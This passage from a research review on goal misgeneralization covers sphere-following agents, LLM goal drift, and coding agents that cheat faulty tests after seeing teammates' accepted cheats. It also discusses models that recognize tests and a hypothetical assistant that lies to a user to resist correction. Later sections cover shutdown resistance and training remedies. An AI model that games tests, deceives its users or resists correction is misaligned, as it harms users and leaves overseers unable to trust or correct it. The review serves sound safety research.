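They removed these in turn, with ten training runs for each version. Without the memory, the expert or the attention loss, the agent could not solve even part of the task. Without dropout, it followed the partner but could not continue once the partner had gone. In worlds with obstacles, an agent trained without any randomization hardly learned, and one trained with non-automatic randomization did well on only some tasks.

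The full agent showed the robustness that this kind of training is meant to produce. It followed the partner and remembered the route across most combinations of terrain and obstacles, including many outside the training range. When terrain and obstacles were both well outside that range, it no longer remembered the route but still followed almost perfectly. Although it had never met a partner that moved erratically, it could learn and remember the route when up to 30 percent of the partner's movement was noise, and could still follow at 50 percent. In 1,000 trials, it always went around the loop in the direction the partner had shown.

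The agent copied wrong demonstrations just as faithfully. When the partner visited the spheres in a wrong order and then disappeared, the agent kept repeating that order alone. In another episode, the partner took the right route for 900 steps and then switched to a wrong one, and the agent followed, even though it had just been earning reward on the right route. The researchers also found a neuron in the agent's memory that was active whenever the agent was inside a sphere, whether the sphere gave a reward or a penalty.

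Shah and colleagues measured the effect with an "anti-expert", a partner that always went to a wrong sphere next. They used 100 randomly generated worlds with five spheres and kept the anti-expert present throughout. The agent kept following it and scored far below a policy that acted at random. Doing nothing or moving at random usually scores 0 or 1, while following the anti-expert led to repeated penalties. To do well, the agent would have had to notice the first penalty, stop following and try other orders. It had the information to do this, since its past reward was one of its inputs.

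Following the partner had always been right in training, so the agent's rewards never discouraged it. The agent's target seems to have been to go where the partner goes or, once the partner has left, where the partner went. It could do the latter only because it had memory, which let it keep to the wrong route after the partner disappeared, even as it continued to collect penalties. This is the clearest case in a trained network of memory extending the pursuit of a wrong target, but it lacks a proper comparison because the version without memory never learned to follow the partner.

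A related agent did learn to use its reward. To track how training progressed, Bhoopchand and colleagues used a measure of how much the agent gained from its partner:

*CT* = ½(*A*_full − *A*_solo)/*E* + ½(*A*_half − *A*_solo)/*E*

*E* is the partner's score. The three *A* terms are the agent's scores with the partner present throughout, absent throughout, and present only for the first half. An agent that does not use its partner scores about 0 on this metric. One that follows its partner but remembers nothing scores about 0.75, and one that also remembers scores about 1.

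They trained this agent without randomization, in a small, flat world with four spheres and no obstacles. Its *CT* rose to 0.75 as it learned to follow and then approached 1 as it learned to remember. *CT* then fell back towards 0 while the agent's score kept rising, because the agent had begun to work out the right route by trial and error and then run it more efficiently than the partner did. Agents that had not first learned to follow never learned to do this.

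When the researchers repeated the training with automatic randomization of the world's size, *CT* rose close to 1 and stayed above 0.7. The agent kept relying on its partner and never progressed to testing routes for itself.

These runs show that a network of this kind can learn to use its reward to find the right order, so MEDAL-ADR's failure with the anti-expert need not come from the network's design or from missing information. The runs do not show that varied training in general keeps agents following a proxy, for three reasons. Larger worlds make each trial of a route slower, which makes copying more attractive. The algorithm also used *CT* to decide when to enlarge or shrink the worlds, which kept training in conditions that favored copying. The two training curves each come from a single representative run. Because the partner was always right in both runs, they also don't show whether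 the agent that tested routes would have abandoned a wrong partner.

### Language models and what they find in their context

A language model's memory during deployment is its context, the text it has received and written so far. The context can contain instructions and examples as well as results, so it can include information about the target that a robot's memory usually lacks. The context can also move the target in the wrong direction.

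Shah and colleagues gave an early example with Gopher, a language model from 2021. They prompted it to evaluate expressions such as *x* + *y* − 3 by asking the user for any unknown values and then giving the answer. The prompt contained ten worked examples, each with exactly two unknowns. Gopher handled expressions with one or three unknowns correctly, but when there were none, as in 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" before answering. The instructions covered this case, because they mentioned "zero or more unknown variables" and called for the answer once all values were known. But the examples also fit the goal of asking at least one question first, and Gopher's behavior matched that goal. Gopher picked up this proxy from its context during deployment, with no change to its weights.

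More recent models can also use a record of past attempts mainly as examples to copy. *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) tested language models that tried a task repeatedly, with each attempt and its score added to the context. Some runs used the true scores. In others, the researchers flipped the scores so that the best attempts appeared to be the worst, replaced them with random numbers, or left them out. The models did better with a record than without one, but the improvement was largely the same whatever the scores were. A model that ignores its scores cannot use them to correct its target.

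A record can also be out of date. The survey *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (2026) describes two such failures. In "stale imitation", the model keeps copying actions that earned high reward before the reward or the dynamics changed. In "context inertia", a long history outweighs the new evidence.

Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, observed something similar when a model took over another model's work. Goal drift means that an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. They used a stock-trading simulation in which the instructions were to maximize profit, while messages from stakeholders urged the agent to favor environmentally friendly companies. They measured drift as

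*GD* = 0.5 − 0.5 × (money in goal-aligned stocks − money in the others)/(total budget)

which is 0 when all the money follows the instructions and 1 when none does.

Every model except the older GPT-4o-mini resisted the messages for 30 steps with almost no drift. Each of the other models then took over from GPT-4o-mini after it had drifted for 30 steps. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash, which had barely drifted on their own, mostly drifted further. The reasoning versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 usually identified the right goal but did not fully return to it. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini recovered consistently.

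In another experiment, GPT-4o-mini first pursued low emissions as a temporary goal, then another model took over and had to pursue profit. Most of the models that took over put new money into profitable stocks but kept the environmental ones they had inherited. With the longer of two histories, only GPT-5.1 recovered consistently.

Menon and colleagues also had the models maximize profit for 15 steps, then rewrote the original instructions to call for low emissions and left the rest of the context unchanged. The GPT and Gemini models switched goals immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing profit, while the reasoning version usually switched. The models that did not switch were influenced more by the record of their own earlier actions than by a correct statement of the new goal.

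The effect depends on the setting. In a simulated emergency room where the models had to put insured patients first, nearly all the models recovered after taking over from GPT-4o-mini. The takeover after 30 steps of drift used a single GPT-4o-mini run, so the results may partly depend on that run's history.

The feedback an agent sees can be wrong. Suppose the cart's marker is at 4 but a faulty sensor reports −(*x* − 10)² as the reward. The rule that reads the reward will then move the cart to 10, even if it was correctly trained to move the cart to 4. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) studied a similar situation with AI agents that write code.

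Each agent received a programming problem in which one of the visible tests was faulty, so every correct solution failed it. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy particular tests, and told the agent to stop and explain if it could not complete the task. An honest agent could submit correct code that failed the test, or report the fault. Any agent that passed the test had cheated. In most experiments, the agents also saw a record of their teammates' submissions. An automatic check labeled these "accepted" if they passed the visible tests and "rejected" otherwise, so it accepted the cheats and rejected the correct solutions.

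The main model, gpt-5.6-luna, cheated in 7 percent of cases when it worked alone. In teams, 94 percent of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's accepted cheat, compared with 4 percent of those that had seen only honest work. The weights were fixed and the instructions still contained the rule, so the change came from what the agents had read.

Vaid considers two explanations, that the "accepted" label works as permission and that the record supplies a method. In this report's terms, permission would change the agents' target from following the rules to passing the test, while a method would widen the basin of a target they already had by showing them how to reach it.

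There is evidence both that agents treat the record as permission to cheat and that they use it as a source of working code. When agents working alone read only a sentence saying that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no cheat to copy. Without the sentence, and with an empty team record, 4 of 68 cheated. A line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced copying from 96 to 68 percent. These results favor the permission explanation. But 68 percent is still a large share, and most agents also copied a cheat labeled "rejected". In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheats also cheated. This suggests that many agents used the record as a source of working code.

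Clearing the context removed most of the change. When agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those whose first problem had come with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 percent. Clearing the cart's memory would have a similar effect if it had picked up a wrong target from its sensor during the episode.

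Models differed widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw a teammate's accepted cheat. The setting was also narrow. Every task was a programming problem with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments.

Correct feedback did help when it reached the agents in time. When an honest teammate posted a message naming the faulty test and the rule, 20 percent of agents cheated if the record did not label the cheat, compared with 82 percent if the record had already labeled it as accepted. In a separate experiment with unlabeled records and one cheating teammate, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

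## Is a wrong target worse when the agent reaches it more reliably?

A wider basin may do harm if feedback leaves a wrong target in place. *2-D Robustness*, a short note on AI alignment, distinguishes between robustness in a system's capabilities and robustness in having the right objective. It argues that robust capabilities are good only if the objective is equally robust, and that for some systems we might prefer total confusion in a new situation to competence at the wrong thing. But a confused system can do damage too, so the preference should depend on how much harm each kind of failure would do.

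### Comparing the two losses

Suppose a policy has learned a proxy target. It reaches the proxy with probability *s*, which causes a loss *A*, and otherwise it fails in some other way, with an average loss *F*. The expected loss is

*L* = *sA* + (1 − *s*)*F*.

If memory raises *s*, the expected loss changes by the increase in *s* times *A* − *F*. Widening the basin therefore does harm only when *A* is greater than *F*.

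*A* is greater for the agent that followed its partner around colored spheres, because following a wrong partner brought repeated penalties, while standing still would have brought none. The opposite could be true of a delivery robot. If it takes parcels to the wrong loading bay, someone has to carry them across the yard, but if it loses control, it may hit a person. The table uses invented losses for both, with the cart's earlier success rates for *s* (13 percent without memory and 96 percent with it). In CoinRun, the agent misses a reward of 10 whether it dies on the way or runs past the coin, so the width of the basin makes no difference.

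| Case | *A* | *F* | Expected loss without memory | Expected loss with memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Follower | 10 | 0 | 1.3 | 9.6 |
| Delivery robot | 1 | 50 | 43.6 | 3.0 |
| CoinRun | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

These figures assume that the remaining failures are as harmful on average as the ones memory prevented. If they aren't, *F* has to be the loss from failing in the configurations that memory adds to the basin. Suppose the robot crashes when its steering is faulty but stalls harmlessly on a wet floor. Memory that helps only on wet floors would do harm by turning harmless stalls into wrong deliveries, even if the robot's failures did a lot of damage on average.

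Langosco and colleagues suspect that *A* is often the larger loss. They argue that an agent that competently pursues a wrong goal can use its capabilities to reach arbitrarily bad states, while incompetence risks only accidents. An experiment by Shah and colleagues shows how skill can add to the damage. They rewarded an agent for chopping down trees, which grew back more slowly when fewer were left, and let it keep learning as it acted. At first it rarely cut down a tree, and ten were usually standing. As it improved, it cut down nearly all of them, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time before it learned restraint. In a version where trees could not grow back once all were gone, the loss was permanent.

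However, accidents can also do great harm, as the X-15 crash did. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) suggests that in real settings a wrong goal may often lead to a failure of capability, perhaps because it takes the agent into situations it cannot handle. All the examples of goal misgeneralization that the review found were demonstrations, not deployed systems.

Designers usually don't know whether training has produced the proxy. Let *p* be the probability that it has, and *G* the benefit of reaching the intended target. If the agent is equally reliable with either target, widening the basin does harm on average only when

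*pA* > *F* + (1 − *p*)*G*.

If *p* is 20 percent, *F* is zero and *G* is 10, *A* would have to be more than 40. So adding memory can be reasonable even when reaching the proxy would be worse than doing nothing.

### Better predictions with the wrong objective

Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, consider a policy that plans with two learned models. A transition model predicts the next state from the current state and action, and a reward model estimates the reward in each state. The policy uses them to predict where many sequences of actions would lead, and favors the sequence with the highest estimated reward. A better transition model would probably make failures caused by incompetence rarer. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better transition model could increase goal misgeneralization, because the policy would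 plan more competently towards the wrong goal.

Suppose the cart plans one step ahead with a reward model of −(*x* − 10)², while the marker is at 4 and the true gain is −0.5. If its transition model assumes a gain of 1, it chooses a push of 10 and lands at −5. With the correct gain, it chooses a push of −20 and lands at 10. The better transition model turns a failure of competence into the pursuit of a wrong goal, but it also leaves the cart 6 from the marker instead of 9. If the marker had been at −5, the mistaken prediction would have taken the cart to it by luck, and the better model would have made the result worse. More goal misgeneralization does not always mean more loss, because loss also depends on *A* and *F*.

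The argument assumes that the transition model can improve while the reward model stays wrong. It also assumes that bad predictions are the planner's main limitation. If the planner considers too few action sequences to find a good one, predicting their results more accurately may not help much.

Most of the policies discussed so far have no separate models of this kind. Ngo and colleagues want their analysis to cover such "model-free" policies too, but leave open how much these plan implicitly. Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) found direct evidence that at least one does. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, they studied a recurrent network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and a careless push can make the level unsolvable. They trained simple probes to predict from the network's memory whether the agent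 would later push a box off a given square, and in which direction. These probes did far better than probes given only the board. The researchers could also steer the agent by changing these representations, which shows that the plans affected its behavior.

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) examines the same type of network and identifies many channels that directly represent moves the agent is likely to make, either soon or later. It also reports earlier evidence that the network solves more levels when it receives the first observation ten times, which gives it more time to compute before acting. The argument about planners may therefore apply to some policies that nobody designed to plan. But Sokoban's rules never change, so these experiments don't show what happens when such a network learns new dynamics while pursuing a wrong target.

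The same problem can arise in a policy that doesn't plan. The cart's original adaptive rule does no planning, yet a better estimate of the gain makes it better at reaching 10.

### Which failure is easier to notice?

The loss *A* also depends on how long the agent pursues the wrong target. People would notice at once if the delivery robot crashed, but a parcel at the wrong bay may look like a completed delivery. Suppose nobody notices the wrong deliveries for 100 trips, so that *A* is 100 instead of 1. Suppose also that conditions stay the same from trip to trip, so the robot either crashes on its first trip or never does. The expected loss is then 56.5 without memory and 98 with it, so memory now increases the loss in the case where it had seemed most useful.

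While the proxy and the intended target coincide, success at the proxy can look exactly like success at the task. *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor* (2024) says that the agent appears to have learned its task successfully. By contrast, anyone watching the agent that got stuck near the top of the map when researchers inverted its view would have recognized that it was broken.

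A wide basin can make the wrong target harder to notice. If engineers tested the cart with many motors but always left the marker at 10, they would choose the adaptive rule, and its high score would give them no reason to investigate further. The fixed rule's failures might have led someone to examine it more closely.

More tests of the same kind may not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues are most concerned with shifts in which almost none of the training levels separate the two goals but almost all of the deployment levels do. If a proportion α of training levels separate the goals, the chance that at least one of *n* test levels drawn from the same distribution does so is 1 − (1 − α)ⁿ. If α is one in a thousand, 100 tests have less than a 10 percent chance of including such a level.

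*Getting By Goal Misgeneralization* studies another approach in CoinRun, in which the agent asks an expert for help when a situation seems unfamiliar. An adaptive agent might need to tell different kinds of unfamiliarity apart, because it can handle a slippery floor alone but needs help when the coin is in a new place.

Once a test separates the proxy from the intended target, a stable target is easier to find than an erratic one. If a policy always chooses the proxy, a single separating test shows the problem. If it fails in only 5 percent of such tests, engineers need 59 of them for a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one failure. Engineers can also use a stable target to predict what the policy will do elsewhere. For example, if they know that the CoinRun agent prefers moving right, they can predict that it will run past a coin in the middle of a level.

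But not every wrong target is that stable. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied one of the maze agents that Langosco and colleagues had trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. The agent went to the cheese in some mazes and to the corner in others. Across about 5,000 mazes where it had to choose, three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4 percent accuracy, compared with 71.4 percent for always guessing "cheese". The target therefore depended partly on the maze, and a test in one maze might have misled testers about what the agent would do in another.

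Failures may also be inconsistent because the system has no stable goal in that situation. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) ran language models from 2025 repeatedly on the same questions and programming tasks. They divided the models' error into bias, from giving the same wrong answer consistently, and variance, from giving different answers on different runs. Variance made up a larger share of the error the longer the models reasoned or acted. In one family of models, larger models were more consistent on easy questions but tended to be less consistent on the hardest ones, though the second trend was noisy. The paper concludes that future failures may resemble industrial accidents more often than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal.

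If they are right, assuming a high *s* may exaggerate the danger from a wrong target on long tasks. But they measured the share of error due to variance, which can rise even as the amount of error due to variance falls. For example, if a model's total error drops from 20 to 5 while the share due to variance rises from 50 to 80 percent, the error due to variance falls from 10 to 4. Their method also suggests checking an agent by running it several times and comparing the results. This can reveal erratic failures, but it won't detect a policy that always reaches the same wrong target.

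Some systems may behave differently when they recognize a test. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) note in the *International AI Safety Report* that models now distinguish tests from real use more often, which makes testing before release less reliable. Tests might therefore entirely miss a target that is stable in deployment.

### Attempts to correct the agent as perturbations

People who notice a wrong target still have to stop the agent or change the target. In a comment on Flint's essay, Rohin Shah argued that as AI systems become more general, they will withstand more perturbations, possibly including attempts to turn them off. According to *2-D Robustness*, withstanding such attempts depends on whether the system's capabilities generalize to situations where people try to shut it down.

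An agent can have a wide basin over dynamics without this kind of resistance. Suppose someone sees the cart heading for 10 and tries to hold it back by turning the motor down to a gain of 0.3. The cart still reaches 10 in three steps, even with pushes limited to 20, but only because the adaptive rule already compensates for changes in gain by pushing harder. If the person cuts the power instead, the gain becomes zero and the cart stops. It has no action that could restore the power.

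An agent could resist more actively if its actions affected the people or equipment that might stop it. If a planner's transition model predicted that a shutdown would keep it from its target, the planner might prefer plans that avoided the shutdown. Better predictions could also make a wrong objective more dangerous in this way. A model that predicts only friction or motor gain gives the planner no basis for such a plan.

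Shah and colleagues describe a hypothetical assistant that has learned to arrange meetings in restaurants rather than wherever its user, Alice, prefers. When Alice asks for a video call during the COVID-19 pandemic, the assistant tries to change her mind by falsely telling her that vaccinated people can't catch the disease. Her request is an attempt to correct the assistant, which can resist because it can talk to her.

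A system that resists outside disturbances may still be easy to redirect by changing its internal state, a property Flint calls retargetability. Mini and colleagues found 11 channels in the maze network that tracked the position of the cheese. By setting one of 32,768 activations to a high value, they often made the agent ignore the real cheese and go to a place they chose. The agent used its existing maze-solving skill to get there, without any retraining.

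Mini and colleagues changed part of the network that tracks the cheese, the intended target. This gave them only partial control over where the agent went, and their control was weaker for places far from the route to the top right corner. The tendency to head for that corner, the proxy target, probably remained and competed with the change.

Some internal changes may not last either. If someone overwrites the cart's estimate of the gain, its simple adaptive rule soon replaces that estimate, and the cart continues to 10. If someone changes the constant 10 in the rule to 4, the change lasts, and the cart's adaptability then protects the new target. To redirect a trained network this way, people need access to it and have to know which part to change.

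A test of whether a policy resists correction would need a test distribution ν that includes attempts at correction, such as pressing the off switch, blocking the agent's path, giving it a new instruction or editing its memory or weights. The agent would also need the same means of interfering with them that it has in deployment, because a robot that cannot reach its off switch in the test will never appear to resist being turned off.

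Comparing the policy with and without memory would show whether adaptation made correction harder. It would also help to test matching disturbances that aren't corrections, such as the wind closing a door that an operator would otherwise close. If the agent gets around both doors equally often, its general robustness may explain the result. If it works harder to get past the operator's door, or tries to keep the operator from closing it, the agent is responding to the correction itself.

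## Which changes in training move the target instead of widening its basin?

Training the right target from the start would avoid having to correct it later. More varied training may help, depending on what varies. With the cart, designers could vary the motor's gain, which is part of the dynamics. They could also vary the marker's position, so that the intended target and the proxy are in different places in some episodes.

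Suppose the marker stands somewhere other than 10 in a fraction α of training episodes, and the cart earns a reward of 1 for stopping at it. Suppose also that a policy reaches its target with probability *s*, whether that target is the marker or 10. A policy that goes to the marker earns *s* on average, and one that goes to 10 earns *s*(1 − α). The difference is

*s* − *s*(1 − α) = *s*α.

Training with many gains, and giving the policy memory to cope with them, raises *s*. But if the marker never moves, α is zero, and so is the difference, however large *s* becomes. Reward then leaves the choice of target open. Moving the marker raises α, and reward begins to favor the intended target. The argument therefore makes these predictions:

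| | Marker always at 10 | Marker sometimes elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Gain always 1 | Either target, narrow basin | Intended target, narrow basin |
| Gain varies | Either target, wide basin | Intended target, wide basin |

The right-hand column holds only if the difference is large enough to affect training, which depends on both *s* and α. If the marker moves in 10 percent of episodes, a policy that succeeds for 13 percent of gains, like the cart's fixed rule, loses 0.013 by pursuing the proxy. One that succeeds for 96 percent, like the adaptive rule, loses 0.096. Adaptation may therefore help training correct a wrong target, as long as some episodes separate it from the intended one.

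Varying the dynamics can also rule out some proxies. "Push by 10 and stop" takes the cart from 0 to the marker only when the gain is 1, so training with other gains would penalize it. "Go to 10" still takes the cart to the marker when the gain changes, so this training would not rule it out. A change in training can favor one target over another only if the two call for different behavior in some of the new episodes.

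### Separating the targets by hand

In CoinRun, the simplest way to separate the targets is to move the coin. Langosco and colleagues trained a series of agents with the coin placed randomly in some of the levels. Doing this in just 2 percent of training levels made the agents much less likely to run past the coin in the test, and doing it in more levels helped further. The levels already varied in other ways, but only moving the coin changed the target.

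Shah and colleagues repeated the test with a wider range of coin positions. Agents trained with the coin anywhere in the last 20 percent of the level learned to collect it wherever it was. These agents had memory (an LSTM), unlike those that Langosco and colleagues trained. So a policy with memory can learn the CoinRun proxy, and moving the coin in training can prevent this. The experiment included no agents without memory, so it doesn't show whether memory made the proxy harder to remove.

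Lengthening training episodes can move the target, even though episode length has no obvious connection to the goal. Shah and colleagues trained agents in a grid where collecting an apple earns 1 point and running into a monster loses 1. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys a monster when the two meet. One agent trained on 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present, so collecting shields was nearly always useful. In a 200-step test, it kept collecting shields after it had destroyed the monsters, and it collected fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes. An agent trained on 100-step episodes behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200. The longer episodes included times without monsters, when shields were no longer worth collecting.

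The developers of the agent that followed its partner around colored spheres suggested training it with a wider range of partners so that it learns to be selective. Shah and colleagues pass on this suggestion but don't report a test of it. If some training partners took a wrong route, following them would bring penalties, and the agent would earn more by using its past reward to decide whether to follow. Its memory could then help it leave a bad partner. But if those training partners were wrong from the start, the agent might not learn to leave one that goes wrong after 900 steps, as one did in the earlier tests.

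### Searching for levels where the policy falls short

In the CoinRun experiments, the researchers already knew which coincidence to break. Abdel Sadek and colleagues studied a way of finding the separating levels without knowing the proxy beforehand. It relies on regret, the amount by which a policy falls short of the best that any policy could do. Let *V*(π, ℓ) be the average return of policy π in level ℓ, where return is the total reward with later rewards counting slightly less. The regret is

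*G*(π, ℓ) = max_π′ *V*(π′, ℓ) − *V*(π, ℓ).

Ordinary training looks for the policy with the highest average return over a fixed mix of levels. Minimax-regret training looks for the policy whose regret is smallest in the worst case:

min_π max_Λ E_ℓ∼Λ[*G*(π, ℓ)]

Here Λ is a mix of levels, and a second algorithm, the adversary, chooses it to maximize the current policy's regret.

In the earlier example, the cart's marker is away from 10 in one training level out of a thousand. A policy that always goes to 10 loses only 0.001 on average, but its regret in that one level is 1. The adversary would therefore present that level repeatedly, and the policy would lose 1 on average instead of 0.001 by ignoring the marker. Once the policy went to the marker, its regret in that level would fall to zero and the adversary would move on to other levels.

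An adversary that chooses the levels where the policy earns the least tends to choose impossible levels, because no policy can earn anything in them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested such an adversary in mazes where a mouse looks for cheese. In most runs, the mouse had no path to the cheese in about 80 percent of the levels the adversary kept, compared with 18 percent of the ordinary training levels. The resulting policies did badly even in ordinary levels. Impossible levels have zero regret, so choosing them does not help an adversary that maximizes regret.

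The paper proves one theorem about each kind of training. Both cover training that stops within a margin ε of the best value of its objective. In the first theorem, returns lie between 0 and 1, and at most a fraction ε of training levels distinguish the proxy from the true goal. Ordinary training may then produce a policy that pursues the proxy perfectly in deployment. If a fraction β of deployment levels distinguish the two, and pursuing the proxy can lower the return by more than *C* in each of them, the policy's average return can be more than β*C* below the best.

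According to the second theorem, minimax-regret training can't produce such a policy, because any policy within ε of the smallest worst-case regret is also within ε of the best average return in deployment. If a policy can see everything about its level, some policy is optimal in every level, so the smallest worst-case regret is zero. A policy within ε of that minimum has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels the adversary could have chosen, including the deployment mix.

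The theorem has four main assumptions:

- The adversary can create every kind of level that will occur in deployment.
- The reward is correct in all of them, including the rare ones.
- Training comes close to the minimax solution. An adversary that only approximately maximizes regret weakens the guarantee in proportion to its error.
- The policy can see everything about the level it is in.

The method moves the target only if the first assumption holds. If the adversary could choose the cart's gain but not the marker's position, a policy that went to 10 under every gain would have almost no regret. Minimax-regret training would then widen the proxy's basin, much as ordinary training with varied gains does.

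The fourth assumption fails when memory matters, because the dynamics are then hidden. Suppose the cart gets one push to reach the marker, and its motor is equally likely to be wired either way. Every policy then has an average regret of at least one half. Now add levels in which the policy can see the wiring but the marker has moved. A policy that goes to the wrong place in half of these attempts also has a regret of one half, so correcting it would not reduce the worst-case regret. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that the guarantee weakens by the difference between the unavoidable regret in the worst mix of levels and the unavoidable regret in deployment. If the cart had several pushes, memory would help, because the first push would reveal the wiring and little of the regret would be unavoidable.

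### How well the search worked

The experiments used three kinds of maze, all on a 13-by-13 grid. In the first, the mouse earns a reward for reaching cheese that is usually in the top left corner. In the second, the cheese is usually on a dish, and the proxy is to go to the dish. The third is a version of the earlier keys-and-chests task, where the proxy is to collect keys. Its levels usually have 3 keys and 10 chests, but the separating levels have 10 keys and 3 chests. The researchers varied the share of separating levels in the training mix from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10, and also tried training with none.

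The simpler of two adversaries samples levels from the training mix, estimates the policy's regret on each, and keeps those with the highest regret for further training. With batches of 256 levels, a type of level that makes up one in a thousand appears about once every four batches. Ordinary training discards such a level after using it, but the adversary can keep it for as long as the policy does badly on it. The more advanced adversary also alters copies of the levels it has kept, for example by adding or removing walls.

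With ordinary training, policies pursued the proxy in the corner and key mazes unless at least about 10 percent of levels separated it from the intended target. In the dish maze, 1 percent was enough to prevent this. The policies that pursued the proxy still did well in ordinary levels and scored highly on the proxy in the separating ones, so they were not simply incompetent. Training for longer helped only a little. When separating levels were very rare in the dish maze, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training could not match what most of the regret methods achieved in 200 million.

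In the corner maze, all the regret methods worked when 1 percent of levels separated the targets, and some worked with fewer. The advanced adversary did best when the highest possible return was calculated exactly. It then largely prevented the agent from learning the proxy in all three mazes, even when only 1 level in 100,000 separated the targets.

Designers can rarely calculate the highest possible return, so the practical version estimates regret as the best return ever achieved in a level minus the current average. If a policy has never happened to do well in a level, this estimate is zero, even if a better policy could earn much more. In the key maze, a policy is unlikely to do well in the separating levels by chance because chests are rare. As a result, the advanced adversary using this estimate did worse in that maze than ordinary training.

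The adversary also has to find a separating level before it can use one. Every method failed when the training mix contained none and the alterations could not create any. When the advanced adversary could move the cheese or change the numbers of keys and chests, it prevented policies from learning the proxy even if the mix started without separating levels. Some of the successful policies still failed to reach the cheese in particular places.

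The way a policy receives its observations also affects the target. The dish maze was designed to repeat the dish's position in six layers of the input and show the cheese's position in only one. When the dish also had only one layer, even ordinary training was fairly resistant to the proxy. Adding layers made ordinary training much more vulnerable but hardly changed how often the adversary picked separating levels.

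None of these policies had memory, because the researchers replaced the LSTM in their network with a layer that keeps no information from one step to the next. All three mazes were also fully visible. The results therefore show that choosing different training levels can move a target, but they don't show whether this works as well for a policy that adapts during the episode.

### Retraining on a second goal

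If designers discover after training that a policy has learned a proxy, they may retrain it on the intended goal. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) examined what remains of a first goal after training on a second. Their agents moved through 8-by-8 mazes to reach an object with a given color and shape, such as a red cross. They trained 12 agents on one object each, then trained copies of each on a second object, which gave 108 agents in all. They then tested each agent in mazes with two objects, using all 276 pairs of 24 objects, and recorded which object it reached first. Some objects had a color or shape that no agent had trained on.

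Training had never required the agents to choose between these objects, so they could have behaved erratically. To test for this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that

*P*(*A* before *B*) = 1/(1 + e^−(score of *A* − score of *B*)).

They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict the rest. In 89.7 percent of the held-out pairs, the scores correctly predicted which object an agent would more often reach first. This figure leaves out near-ties and includes 190 further agents that had trained with a second, unrewarded object in the maze. The agents' preferences in new situations were therefore fairly coherent.

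After training on a second object, the agents also kept some of their preference for the color and shape of the first, even if the second had neither. If the two objects shared a feature, training strengthened the preference for that feature, and the new object's other feature gained much less value than it would have otherwise.

Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a value and an object is worth the sum of its features. Training raises the values of the goal's features until the goal is worth a fixed amount, and then stops. Take a simplified version in which that amount is 1, all values start at zero, and every feature is equally easy to learn. Training on a red diamond gives red and diamond a value of 0.5 each. A red cross is then already worth 0.5, so training on it adds only 0.25 each to red and cross:

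| | Red | Diamond | Cross | Red diamond | Red cross |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After training on the red diamond | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| After further training on the red cross | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 1 |

In this simplified case, the agent reliably goes to the red cross when it is the only object, but still prefers the red diamond when both are present. The real agents learned some features more easily than others, so the table illustrates how an old goal can persist but does not predict what any one agent will do. The full model predicted the preferred object in 88 percent of pairs. A version that used only the last training goal was right in 77 percent, so the earlier goal mattered. A version that used both goals but ignored their order reached 87 percent.

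A policy can therefore do well in retraining while keeping much of its preference for the proxy. For the 108 agents, the second stage of training contained only the new object, so preferring the old one didn't reduce their reward. Retraining should probably include situations where the old and new goals are both available and lead to different places. In the simplified model, if the old object is in the maze but earns no reward, training lowers the value of any feature that only the old object has. For the cart, this would mean retraining with the marker away from 10 while 10 is still within reach.

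These results come from small mazes and small convolutional networks, a type designed for images. The networks had no memory, and Brown and Young trained each agent only once. A larger network or longer retraining might erase more of the old goal.

### Keeping several possible goals

Another approach is to keep every goal that fits the training data and ask a person when they disagree. Shah and colleagues relate this to work from 2016 and 2017 on agents that are uncertain about their reward. They also give an example in which an assistant learns to book flights from Alice's past choices. Alice dislikes stops most of all, and she also dislikes night flights and high prices. Both of her past choices were direct night flights. Two sets of weights fit them:

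| | Price | Stops | Night flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Alice wants | −1 | −5 | −3 |
| What the assistant learns | 1 | −5 | 2 |

With the second set, the assistant books expensive night flights, as if Alice liked them. If it had kept both sets, it would have found that they led to different flights and could have asked Alice which she preferred.

Shah and colleagues point out that an agent may ask too often if it acts only when all its candidate goals agree. If it averages over them instead, the result depends heavily on how likely it considered each one beforehand. Finding the candidates is also difficult. A common method is to train several networks separately and see where they disagree, but networks with the same biases may all learn the same proxy. Langosco and colleagues found that their agents pursued the wrong goals consistently across repeated training runs, so a group of such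 agents would probably all have run past the coin.

Later work has tried to avoid listing the goals. The CoinRun agent that asks a mentor for help only needs to recognize when a situation is unfamiliar. Abdel Sadek and colleagues mention a 2023 thesis in which Giulio Starace described the task to the agent in words, hoping to make the intended goal easier to learn. They suggest that future training methods could treat the true goal as undecided in rare levels and encourage safe behavior there.

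### Knowing which coincidences to break

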